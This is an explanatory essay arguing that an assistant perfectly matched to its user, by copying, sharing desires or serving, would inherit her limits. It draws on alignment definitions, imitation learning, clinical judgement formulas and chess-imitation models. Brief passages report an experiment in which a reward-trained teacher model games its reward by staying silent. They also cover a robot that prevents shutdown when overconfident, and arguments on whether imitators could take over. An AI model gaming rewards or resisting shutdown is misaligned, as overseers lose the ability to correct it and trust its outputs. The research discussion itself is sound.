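# Why perfect alignment to a user would make an assistant a poor assistant

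## What does it mean for an assistant to be perfectly aligned with its user?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act according to what people want or value. Much of the writing on it concerns whole societies, whose members disagree. A smaller version of the problem is to align one assistant with only one person. The assistant might be a chatbot that answers her questions or an agent that books her flights and checks her proofs.

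One would expect such an assistant to become more useful as it becomes better aligned with its user. There is an argument that at the limit the opposite happens. An assistant that matched its user perfectly would have her tiredness, her habits and her tastes, and she has those already. To be of use it must differ from her somewhere. Nobody appears to have published the argument in quite these terms, so it has no author to name. Its parts turn up separately, in work on imitation, on personalised advisers and on how machines infer what people want. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

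1. Every person has limitations (traits that keep her from getting what she wants, such as tiredness or a short memory), habits and tastes, and all of them shape what she does.
2. An assistant perfectly aligned with a person is the same as that person in everything that shapes what it does.
3. So an assistant perfectly aligned with a person has her limitations, her habits and her tastes.
4. An assistant with her limitations fails where she fails, so it is least help where she most needs it.
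5. So a perfectly aligned assistant is a poor assistant, and a useful one must differ from its user in some respects.

The argument depends on step 2, the claim that perfect alignment means sameness. Without it, nothing connects alignment with tiredness. Hardly anyone would dispute step 1. Step 4 is more debatable, because even an exact duplicate gives its user a second pair of hands, but that objection only affects how poor the assistant would be.

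The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because step 5 doesn't specify whether the assistant differs from its user in ability, information, errors or aims. Tiredness supports a difference only in ability and errors. A further argument is needed to show that the assistant's aims should differ too. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) offers an argument of this kind, in a formal study of cases where an assistant that ranks the options differently from the human helps her choose better.

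### An editor and her assistants

Suppose an editor proofreads badly after 10 p.m., likes short sentences and always orders the same lunch. Her bad proofreading is a limitation. Her liking for short sentences is a taste, which needs no justification and is part of what she wants. Her lunch order is a habit, which may or may not express a preference. She may love the cheese sandwich, or she may have stopped reading the menu years ago.

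Quite different assistants could pass for perfectly aligned with her:

- A **copying assistant** does whatever its user would do in the same situation.
- A **desire-sharing assistant** has the user's desires as its own, so that it wants coffee when she does.
- A **serving assistant** has the aim that the user's desires be satisfied, whatever it would do or like itself.

| | Proofs at 11 p.m. | Lunch | Her prose |
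|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Reads them as badly as she would | Places the order she would place | Writes short sentences, as she would |
| Desire-sharing | Wants them clean, and wants to stop for the night | Wants the sandwich for itself | Likes short sentences, so writes them |
| Serving | Reads them as well as it can | Gets her the sandwich, if that is what she wants | Writes short sentences because she likes them |

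An assistant that shares its user's desires goes wrong most plainly with a desire like wanting lunch, because it would want to eat the lunch itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this point about coffee in a 2023 lecture, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, where he concluded that "imitation learning is not alignment." He said that whether systems that learn to imitate humans might end up aligned with them by accident depends on the kind of goal they pick up. Some goals are common, such as mitigating climate change, which satisfies everyone who wants it no matter who does it. Others are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. Russell wants to drink coffee in the morning, and a robot that has noticed this should make him a cup, but a robot that had acquired his goal unchanged would drink the coffee itself. People have many indexical goals, and some,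 such as Russell's example of becoming ruler of the universe, would be much worse for a machine to have.

If *L(x)* means "*x* eats the sandwich", the editor wants *L(editor)*. The desire-sharing assistant adopts her desire but replaces *x* with itself, so it wants *L(assistant)*. The serving assistant also wants *L(editor)*, although it has no appetite. A common goal such as "the proofs are clean" has no *x* to replace, so both assistants want the same thing.

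The example of the editor checking proofs late at night involves both kinds of goal. She wants clean proofs, and a desire-sharing assistant wants them just as much. It need not miss errors as she does when tired, because tiredness is not a desire. But at eleven she also wants to go to bed. That desire is indexical, so an assistant that shared it would itself want to stop work. The serving assistant wants *her* to get to bed, which gives it a reason to take over the proofs.

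When writing her prose, all the assistants may produce the same page, and their different reasons for writing it become apparent only in an unusual case. For example, she might be ghostwriting a speech for a client who loves long, rolling sentences, and want to please the client. The copying assistant does as well as she would, and slips back into short sentences as she would. The desire-sharing assistant wants to please the client but dislikes every paragraph it writes, because it shares her preference for short sentences. The serving assistant has no such preference to overcome.

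### Random lapses and systematic biases

"Reads them as badly as she would" can mean two things, because people err in two ways. A **random lapse** varies from one occasion to the next and averages out. A **systematic bias** leans the same way every time, so that averaging does not remove it. If a person estimates some quantity over and over, her error on occasion *i* is

*eᵢ = b + rᵢ*

where *b* is the bias and *rᵢ* is a random part that is zero on average. Over many independent estimates the random parts cancel and the mean error settles at *b*.

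Proofreading works in a similar way. Suppose that late at night the editor misses any given typing error with a probability of 0.3, and that each reading is independent of the last. On average, 9 errors in 100 remain after two readings, and about 3 after three. But if she also believes that "accomodate" is the correct spelling, she will leave it in even after a hundred readings. Another pass is enough for the random lapses, and even an assistant no better than she is could provide it if its lapses fell in different places from hers. To correct the misspelling, she needs a reader who knows how the word is spelled.

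Tiredness involves both lapses and biases. Each comma she misses is a random lapse, but she consistently misses more of them after 10 p.m., which is a bias. An assistant that copied her could take on the lapses, the biases or both, depending on how it copied her, and step 3 of the argument doesn't specify that.

### What researchers mean by "aligned"

None of the best-known definitions of alignment requires an assistant to resemble its user. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. He meant this to describe the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is still aligned in Christiano's sense, even if she prefers oranges. Telling it about her preference would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.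 By the same reasoning, an assistant that is more alert than the editor at 11 p.m. is no less aligned with her. It doesn't even need to care about her books for their own sake, just as a freelance proofreader can work hard for the fee.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes alignment as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank different outcomes. Agent A is maximally aligned with agent B if A "completely internalizes" B's desires, meaning that A's only desire is to see B's desires satisfied.

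The word "internalizes" alone would suit the desire-sharing assistant, but the gloss describes the serving assistant, and the two cannot both be maximally aligned. If one sandwich is left, the editor would rather eat it herself than have her assistant eat it. A serving assistant agrees with her. A desire-sharing assistant has her desire to eat the sandwich, so it prefers the opposite, and their rankings of these two outcomes don't overlap at all. The gloss also implies that an assistant perfectly aligned with a normal human has a mind quite unlike that human's. The editor has many desires, such as for sleep and sandwiches, and hardly any of them is a desire that someone's desires be satisfied, whereas her maximally aligned assistant has only that desire.

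In a footnote to the definition, Askell and colleagues point out that even a maximally aligned agent can fail to act as B desires, because it is mistaken about B's desires or about the world, or because it cannot carry out the action it intends. So a perfectly aligned assistant may indeed be a poor one, but because it is ignorant or incompetent, not because it is like the user. More knowledge and skill would fix this without changing its aim. The authors also list open questions, including what exactly "overlap" means and how large the space of maximally aligned agents is. Step 2 of the argument nearly answers the second question, since it implies that only duplicates of the user would qualify. The footnote suggests a far larger space, because agents with very different beliefs and abilities could all have the same desire.

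A stricter definition requires the assistant to know much more. In *Total alignment* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's early writers, calls an advanced agent "totally aligned" when it can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, and so captures every distinction that people would make, or should make, between good and bad outcomes. An assistant that confused apples with oranges would not qualify. But the definition concerns only the value of outcomes, so an assistant could know exactly how much the editor minds a misprint and never make one itself. The words "or should make" even allow the assistant's assessments to differ from the ones its user would actually give.

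An assistant can share all of its user's aims and still differ from the user in other ways, as a formal model called an assistance game shows. In this game, a human and a robot act in the same environment, and the robot's payoff is the human's. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates Russell's principles for such robots: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In the standard version, the human and the robot have the same utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, but only the human knows what it is. Their aims are therefore identical from the first move, although their information differs and their abilities may too. If "perfectly aligned" means having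 the same utility function, the robot is perfectly aligned with the human without being a copy of them.

Russell is wary of the word "alignment" because it suggests that a machine is lined up with the human once and then let go. In practice, he argues, machines will always be considerably uncertain about human preferences, not least because people do not know their own preferences about situations they have never met. He considers this uncertainty useful because, in solutions of the game, an uncertain robot defers to requests, acts cautiously and lets the human switch it off, since her choice to do so gives it information. It prevents her from switching it off only when it believes that it knows her preferences perfectly. Russell's objection to an assistant that believed itself perfectly aligned would therefore be that it was overconfident, which is a different objection from the one in the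 argument.

### Aligned with what?

Even if alignment means serving the user, we still have to decide what the assistant should serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six possible targets. The assistant might do what its user instructs it to do, what she intends it to do, or what her behaviour reveals she prefers. It might instead do what she would want if she were rational and informed, what is objectively in her interest, or what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

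Of the possible targets for alignment, revealed preferences bring an assistant that serves its user closest to one that copies her. An assistant guided by the editor's behaviour would learn from her sandwich orders, but also from the many proofs she approved at midnight with errors still in them. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have much authority. People choose badly because they are addicted or give far too much weight to the near future, and they adapt their wishes to the little they think they can get. What is good for a person can therefore differ systematically from what she chooses. His fourth target, the informed preference, is a kind of idealised preference, meaning what a person would want if she were better informed and thinking clearly. Using it would filter out many of these errors, but someone would have to decide what to filter.

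In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) proposed a more modest definition, under which an assistant is aligned with its user if it benefits her, does so when she asks, and does so in the way she expects. The last two conditions protect her autonomy. An assistant that quietly swapped the editor's sandwich for a salad might benefit her but would fail both.

If, as the first condition has it, benefiting the user is part of what "aligned" means, then "perfectly aligned but a poor assistant" is close to a contradiction in terms, and step 5 is false by definition. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against a related mistake, inferring misalignment from bad results. An aligned system may cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may cause none, so one has to fix the target in advance and judge the system against it. Likewise,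 the argument here can be tested only if "aligned" and "useful" have separate meanings.

Some authors do not want an assistant to be perfectly aligned with its user because of the harm it could do to other people. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", because a user may turn hers against third parties. They treat alignment as a relation among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, so favouring the user at society's expense is one form of misalignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes replacing the user's preferences with the role of a good assistant as the standard. A good assistant understands and respects the values of the person it helps, but might still refuse if she asked it to harm somebody. These are good reasons for an assistant's aims to differ from its user's, but they do not bear on whether perfect alignment would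 make it bad at helping her.

### Where the idea of sameness comes from

None of these definitions requires sameness, but step 2 is not simply a misunderstanding, because some proposals for building assistants make likeness to the user the goal, or at least the method. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* discusses personalised advisers based on "digital duplicates", models of individual users that encode or approximate their values so that the adviser can help each user live better by her own standards. The duplicate is meant to copy only her values. Großmann reports a more demanding proposal by Keswani and colleagues, "cognitive alignment", under which an AI should arrive at the person's choices through reasoning like hers, for instance by weighing one factor against another as she does. It is not obvious how a designer would reproduce the editor's reasoning faithfully while leaving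 out its shortcuts.

It can seem natural that an assistant should share its user's traits, such as her attitude to risk. Most people are somewhat risk averse, meaning they will accept a lower average return to avoid a chance of a bad result. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers whether an AI agent acting for a risk-averse user should be risk averse too. It concludes that the idea is intuitive but not clearly correct, and that its justification is unclear even if it is correct. The answer depends largely on what risk aversion is. If it is a taste, like a preference for short sentences, an agent that ignored it would fail to serve the user. But an agent that adopted her risk aversion would repeat her mistake if it is a bias that keeps her from getting what she wants.

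The third of Russell's principles may best support the argument. A serving assistant does not know at first what its user wants and has to learn it largely from her behaviour, which the tiredness and the habits already affect. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe the risk that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their values and then optimise for the irrationalities. An assistant that made this mistake with the editor's midnight proofs would conclude that she likes a few misprints and deliberately leave them in.

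## What would an assistant be worth if it did exactly what its user would do?

The argument best fits an assistant that copies its user, because such an assistant matches the user by design. It predicts the user's next action and then performs it. Christiano called this assistant a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed.

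Christiano explains what it would mean for a person to be in the AI's situation by imagining that she operates the AI by remote control. She still acts in her own interest, but her output has the same format as the AI's, such as keystrokes or motor commands. The AI tries to predict that output from its own sensor readings. She may have information that the AI lacks, which makes the prediction harder but doesn't change the task.

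The remote-control reading also gives the right result in Russell's coffee example. Someone steering a robot around her kitchen would have it bring her the coffee, so a robot that predicts her commands well will do the same.

For Christiano, the copycat's main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." It won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Nobody has to write down her values to get this protection, and anyone can understand it. He also thought the obvious complaints had answers. For example, predicting a person need not be a roundabout way to solve her problems, because the predictor can use ordinary problem-solving tools, such as a planning algorithm to guess which plan she will choose.

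### The closest copy can be useless

His main objection is that machines and people have different abilities. Even a machine that is superhuman in many respects may be unable to match a person exactly in others, and the closest copy it can manage may be no help.

In Christiano's example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as she does. She wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which she never does herself.

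Rounder numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose she stacks fast in 80% of trials and fails in 20%, while the robot stacks slowly with probability *s* and fails otherwise. The two do the same thing only when both fail:

*P(same) = 0.2 × (1 − s)*

This is highest when *s* is zero, so a robot built to match her as often as possible would knock the pile over every time.

The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives the same verdict. It takes each thing the robot might do and compares how often the robot does it with how often she does:

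*KL(robot‖human) = s ln(s/0) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/0.2)*

If the robot ever stacks slowly, the first term is infinite, because she never does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is only ln 5, or about 1.6.

Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, behaves differently:

*TV = ½ (0.8 + s + |0.8 − s|)*

It stays at 0.8 for any *s* up to 0.8, and then rises.

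| Robot | Blocks stacked | Same as human | KL(robot‖human) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Stacks slowly in 80% of trials | 80% | 4% | infinite | 0.8 |
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | infinite | 1.0 |

The last robot succeeds more often than she does and is the worst copy in the table.

Christiano claimed only that "many natural definitions" of the best copy favour failure, and the table supports this. But one of his examples, that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the human, is doubtful. A judge who sees a single trial, and knows how often the human and the robot produce each outcome, can guess correctly 90% of the time against either of the first two robots. Total variation also ranks those two robots equally. To prefer the one that stacks, we have to know that she wants the blocks stacked, which we can't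 infer from her success rate alone.

The AI researcher Michael Cohen replied to the essay in the comments under his own post, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He argued that a good predictor minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the human to the robot, and so learns as much as it can of what the human can do. This doesn't help in the block case, because KL(human‖robot) is infinite for every robot that never stacks fast, so it can't be used to rank them. If the robot could manage a fast stack once in a hundred trials, the divergence would be smallest when it did so once and failed the other 99 times, because slow stacking still wouldn't reduce it. Cohen also said that wanting the robot just to solve the task amounts to wishing for a more capable kind of safe AI, which would of course be better than an imitator. This concedes Christiano's point about usefulness.

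One reason to use a measure that rules out the slow stack is safety. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if a bad outcome is impossible under a trusted policy, it remains impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. A limit on total variation doesn't guarantee this. An agent that pursues a reward within such a limit will raise the probability only of the actions that score best, which is dangerous if the reward is faulty. But a finite KL limit rules out everything the person never does, which can include taking ten seconds to stack some blocks as well as starting a war.

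### Copying the wrong part of what she does

In a second example, from Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an AI learns a video game by trying to fool a classifier, a program that guesses whether a human or the AI is playing. The human sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do, so the classifier may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI then tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

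*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, by Wen, Lin and colleagues, describes a similar failure in which imitators learn to repeat the expert's previous action instead of predicting her next one. This works when her actions are strongly correlated over time. Suppose an imitator were trained on the editor, who corrects about one word in a hundred. If it repeated her last decision each time, it would agree with her on about 98% of words but make every correction one word too late.

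In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the human perform the task in a way the machine can copy. The person with the blocks would slow down, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. But this works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the robot can only crawl, he says, their "intersection" cannot move at all. The approach also requires the user to adapt to the assistant's limitations, even though she wanted help with her own.

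### A second pair of hands

Suppose the machine can copy its user exactly. The problem with the blocks disappears, but the argument faces a serious objection. Much of what people want from an assistant is more time, and even an exact copy of the editor would give her that. She could hand it one manuscript while she read another, and both would get the same quality of work.

The effect across a whole economy could be enormous. Karnofsky argues in *The Duplicator* that a machine for instantly copying people would make the world economy explode. Cohen was optimistic about imitators for a similar reason, that they could be very numerous and run much faster than a human thinks. So step 5 is false if "poor assistant" means one that is hardly worth having. An exact copy is worth roughly as much as its user's own hours, and more if it is fast and cheap to run.

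But it is worth that only on tasks the editor can already do, because it adds labour but no skill or knowledge that she lacks. If she cannot read Portuguese, a hundred copies of her cannot translate a Portuguese novel. If she doesn't notice that "accomodate" is misspelled in the proofs, the copies won't either, so she couldn't rely on them to catch such mistakes in her work.

An assistant that did exactly what its user would do might not even add much labour. Suppose a user has been putting off a book's index for three weeks. The assistant will put it off too, and it will stop at 11 p.m., when she would go to bed. To get the extra labour, she needs an assistant that does what she would do if she sat down to the index now. That assistant already differs from her in when it works and what it works on, because somebody has decided which part of her behaviour it should copy.

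A copy may also go out of date. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are frozen once imitation training ends, while the person keeps learning. Someone who studies a linear algebra textbook for several weeks comes to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first. Byrnes predicts that a language model with no training on the subject couldn't do this from the textbook alone, even if it could take notes, because it would understand its notes no better than the book. Nobody has run that experiment, and one commenter objected that models could learn to write explanations they could use later. For everyday changes, such as a publisher's new rule about commas, a note would surely be enough. Byrnes's argument matters more if the editor takes up a new field and expects her copy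 to learn it with her.

Faithful copying may also be inefficient. A commenter on Cohen's post worried that an imitator would waste resources modelling a person's error tendencies and the odd memories that affect her decisions, none of which the task requires. Cohen answered that it only has to model people in the situations they will be in. Even so, the copy would have to include every quirk that affects the editor's proofreading, though she would be better off if it lacked some of them. Christiano came to think that the key problem with mimicry was that learning to imitate someone is often harder than achieving the goal by other means.

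### Copying someone who already has help

In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano proposes that an AI whose user is not good at the task should imitate a human who already has AI assistants. He calls this bootstrapping. For example, a chess player might have one assistant that evaluates moves and another that identifies the key considerations. A new system learns to imitate how she plays with their help, and it can then join her assistants for the next round. He says the process could in principle go well past human level.

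*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents a related method, iterated amplification, which builds up a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. This helps answer the objection that copies add only labour, since enough labour, well divided, can partly substitute for skill. The editor could not check every cross-reference in an encyclopedia in an afternoon, but a thousand copies of her could, and a system that learned from their combined work might do it alone.

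But dividing up the work doesn't remove a bias that all the copies share, such as the editor's misspelling. The assistants need a source of knowledge besides her, or at least a way to test their answers.

Even where the repair succeeds, it does so by giving the assistant abilities that its user lacks when she works alone. It does what she *would* do with better help, so it remains a copy in one sense, but the person it copies is not the one who needs an assistant. Christiano suspected that the approach could make full use of whatever AI abilities were available, and called this "a big open question". (A model may also outperform the people it copies without any such arrangement, as the next section explains.)

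### Safe, but for whom is it useful?

Some researchers recommend imitation for its safety. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and accepted extinction would be imitating humans extremely poorly, which an advanced imitator is unlikely to do.

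Most of their paper rebuts six arguments to the contrary. One is that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first and pursue X by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human plans from optimal ones.

This argument doesn't require the imitator to be a good assistant. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they worry about the competent agents. Their first premise may also hold more because humans are weak than because they are restrained, since nobody has ever had the means to control everyone else. If so, a copy is safe partly because it has our limitations.

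The protection also weakens if developers try to make the copy more useful by training it to earn a reward. A model trained to predict a person must assign some probability to things she would never do, because it hasn't seen enough of her behavior to rule them out, and the reward training can make those things more likely. Cohen and colleagues tested this with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say little or nothing, because the student then gave empty replies, which counted as neutral and were a safe way to earn reward. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly met remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model, acting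 as judge, preferred the original teacher in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

As a remedy, they propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the user, and asks her for help when those models disagree. In theory this restores the guarantee, and the requests become rarer over time. But they did not yet have a practical way to build it, and until the requests tailed off, answering them would take up some of the time the imitator saved her.

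## Does a copy of a person also copy tiredness and mistakes?

That depends on how the copy is made. A crude copy can leave out most of the effects of a person's bad days, while a more faithful one can reproduce her mistakes so well that someone could identify her from them. Psychologists studied crude copies first and found that they often did the person's job better than she did.

### A formula in place of the clinician

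Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist judged the same 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, just under half of whom had been diagnosed with psychosis. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated each patient from least to most psychotic.

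Goldberg then built a model of each psychologist. He looked for the weights on the 11 scores that came closest to reproducing her ratings:

*predicted rating = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁*

The formula's weights came from her ratings alone. Goldberg used the true diagnoses only to score the results, so all the formula's information about psychosis came from her.

The formula usually matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist it was built from. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than their psychologist. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

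Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician is not a machine and "has his days". "Boredom, fatigue, illness, situational and interpersonal distractions all plague him", so the clinician may rate the same profile differently on different occasions. A formula always gives the same scores the same rating. Goldberg had no measure of how tired anybody was, so his results show how much inconsistency reduced the psychologists' accuracy, but not how much of that inconsistency came from fatigue.

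The formula could not copy fatigue, because its 11 scores describe the patient, not the psychologist. If Goldberg had added the time of day as a twelfth input, and psychologists who were tired in the evening tended to rate everyone as more psychotic, the formula would have learned to give more psychotic ratings in the evening too.

### When the person beats her formula

The lens model makes it possible to work out when a formula will do better than its author. Psychologists have used this framework since the 1960s, according to the review *Determinants of linear judgment*, to study how people make predictions. It compares the person's judgements with the truth by relating both to the same cues, such as the 11 scores. Its main equation is

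*r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)*

where

- *r* is the person's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her judgements and the truth;
- *Re* is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth;
- *Rs* is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her judgements;
- *G* is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it reflects how good her weights are;
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave out, so it is high if she knows something about the truth that no weighted sum can express.

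A formula predicts its own output perfectly, so replacing the person with the formula sets *Rs* to 1. This removes the second term and leaves an accuracy of *G·Re*.

A judge with *G* = 0.8, *Re* = 0.7, *Rs* = 0.7 and *C* = 0 has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.39. Her formula reaches 0.56, because all of her departures from it are noise. If *C* is 0.4 instead, the second term adds about 0.20 and her accuracy rises to 0.60. She then beats the formula because she knows something it omits. She and the formula are equally accurate when *C* is about 0.33.

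Goldberg's psychologists had very little of this extra knowledge. Their average values were *G* = 0.68, *Re* = 0.46, *Rs* = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. Departing from her own formula lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.072, while whatever insight the departures contained raised it by about 0.046. The difference is why the formula was slightly more accurate than she was.

The formula drops everything that a weighted sum can't express, insight as well as lapses. Whether that helps depends on the task and on how carefully someone builds the formula. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) discussed the only published case he knew of in which formulas did worse than the people they were modelled on. In that study, by Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74%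 of the firms correctly and their formulas 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own formulas. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and rebuilt the formulas, 72% of the formulas beat the officers.

### How much of the person is in the formula?

To test whether such a formula captures a person's expertise and leaves out her bad days, Dawes compared the judges' formulas with others that used the same cues but not the judges' weights. He and his colleague Corrigan chose weights at random 10,000 times for each task, fixing only their signs so that each cue pointed in a sensible direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The numbers below are average correlations with the truth.

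| Task | Judges | Judges' formulas | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse, set by a rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

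The judges' own weights clearly beat random ones only in the last task, where people learned the right answer after every trial. Equal weights beat the judges' formulas every time. People helped mostly by choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes thought they were good at both. They were much worse at combining the cues.

So these formulas are hardly copies of anyone, since they agree with the judge only in part. They do better than she does largely because of where they disagree with her. For copies of this kind, that counts against step 3 of the argument, but it doesn't help an assistant that is supposed to match its user in everything.

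The formulas do keep any bias in her judgement. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020), a review of the method, describes a study in which Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn and built a formula for a typical expert. The formula tracked the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. Its weights showed that this was because the experts paid too much attention to the length of the ear, a mistake the formula can repeat every time.

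### Copies that keep the mistakes

A neural network can learn far more detail than a weighted sum of 11 scores can, including how people make mistakes. Chess is a good test of this because websites have recorded billions of games and strong programs can measure how bad each move was.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) presented Maia in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Maia is a network that learns to predict the chess move a human will play instead of the best move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one band of ratings, from 1100 to 1900. (A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should win about three games in four.) They listed the best results for five versions, each of which predicted between 50.8% and 52.9% of human moves at the rating level where it was most accurate. Leela, an engine that taught itself to play well, never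 matched more than 46% of human moves. Stockfish, another leading engine, matched between 33% and 41%, depending on the strength it was set to.

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, which the researchers define as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. A weakened engine mostly makes different mistakes from the ones people make. The researchers weakened Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it could search, as chess sites do to make engines beatable, and found that its strongest versions were still the best at predicting even fairly weak players.

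Maia copies a type of player. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) copied individuals by training a separate version of Maia further on the games of each of 400 players. These personal versions predicted moves four to five percentage points more accurately than the best general version, and they did better on every quality of move, from the best ones to serious blunders.

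The researchers then took 100 games by one of the 400 players and checked whose personal model predicted the most moves. This identified the player 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% when they used only the blunders. Purely random blunders would not help identify a player, so many of these must be systematic. The player tends to go wrong in the same way in similar positions, and her model has learned to make the same mistakes.

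The personal models helped only for people who had played at least 5,000 games, and with 1,000 games they did worse than plain Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) lowers the requirement to about 20 games by starting from players the system has already modeled, but the gain is smaller, at about 1.9 percentage points.

General prediction has also improved. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia predicts 51.6%. *Matilda* (2026), a later paper on human-like play, describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Maia-3 still misses more than four moves in ten, and some of those are probably impossible to predict, because a person may play different moves in the same position.

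The strongest players are harder to copy individually. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted an earlier network, Maia-2, to sixteen great players of the twentieth century, and its average accuracy in matching their moves rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They adjusted only a small part of the network for each player, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier result. They doubt that matching single moves is the right measure of style. Adding a limited search cut the accuracy to 26.3% but brought the overall pattern of moves closer to the player's own. They concede that the search may have produced part of this improvement by smoothing out the distribution of moves.

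None of this shows that a network can copy tiredness. Its closest equivalent in online chess is probably time pressure, and the datasets for Maia and Maia-3 both exclude moves that players made with under 30 seconds left. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built a separate network that predicts whether a player is about to blunder. It was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and an engine's score for the position. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the clock, but a copy can learn to err under particular conditions if it has information about them.

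### One player or many

A model trained on human games can also play better than any of the people who played them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on games from the chess site Lichess, with an upper limit on the players' ratings. The networks learned to predict the next characters in a written record of the game, and nobody gave them the rules or told them which moves were good. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

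They reached it only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among the moves it has predicted. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it expects the humans to play it. Close to zero, it nearly always picks the move it considers most likely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that learns the humans' behaviour perfectly and runs at temperature 1 can never do better than the best of them, because its results are an average of theirs. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, which can do better than any individual voter.

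Suppose a position has one good move and ten tempting bad ones, and every player finds the good move 40% of the time. How often a model finds it depends on how the remaining 60% is distributed:

| Whom the model copies | Good move at temperature 1 | Good move near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One player, whose errors are spread evenly over the ten bad moves | 40% | 100% |
| One player, who always makes the same error | 40% | 0% |
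| Ten players, each with a different favourite error | 40% | 100% |
| Ten players, all with the same favourite error | 40% | 0% |

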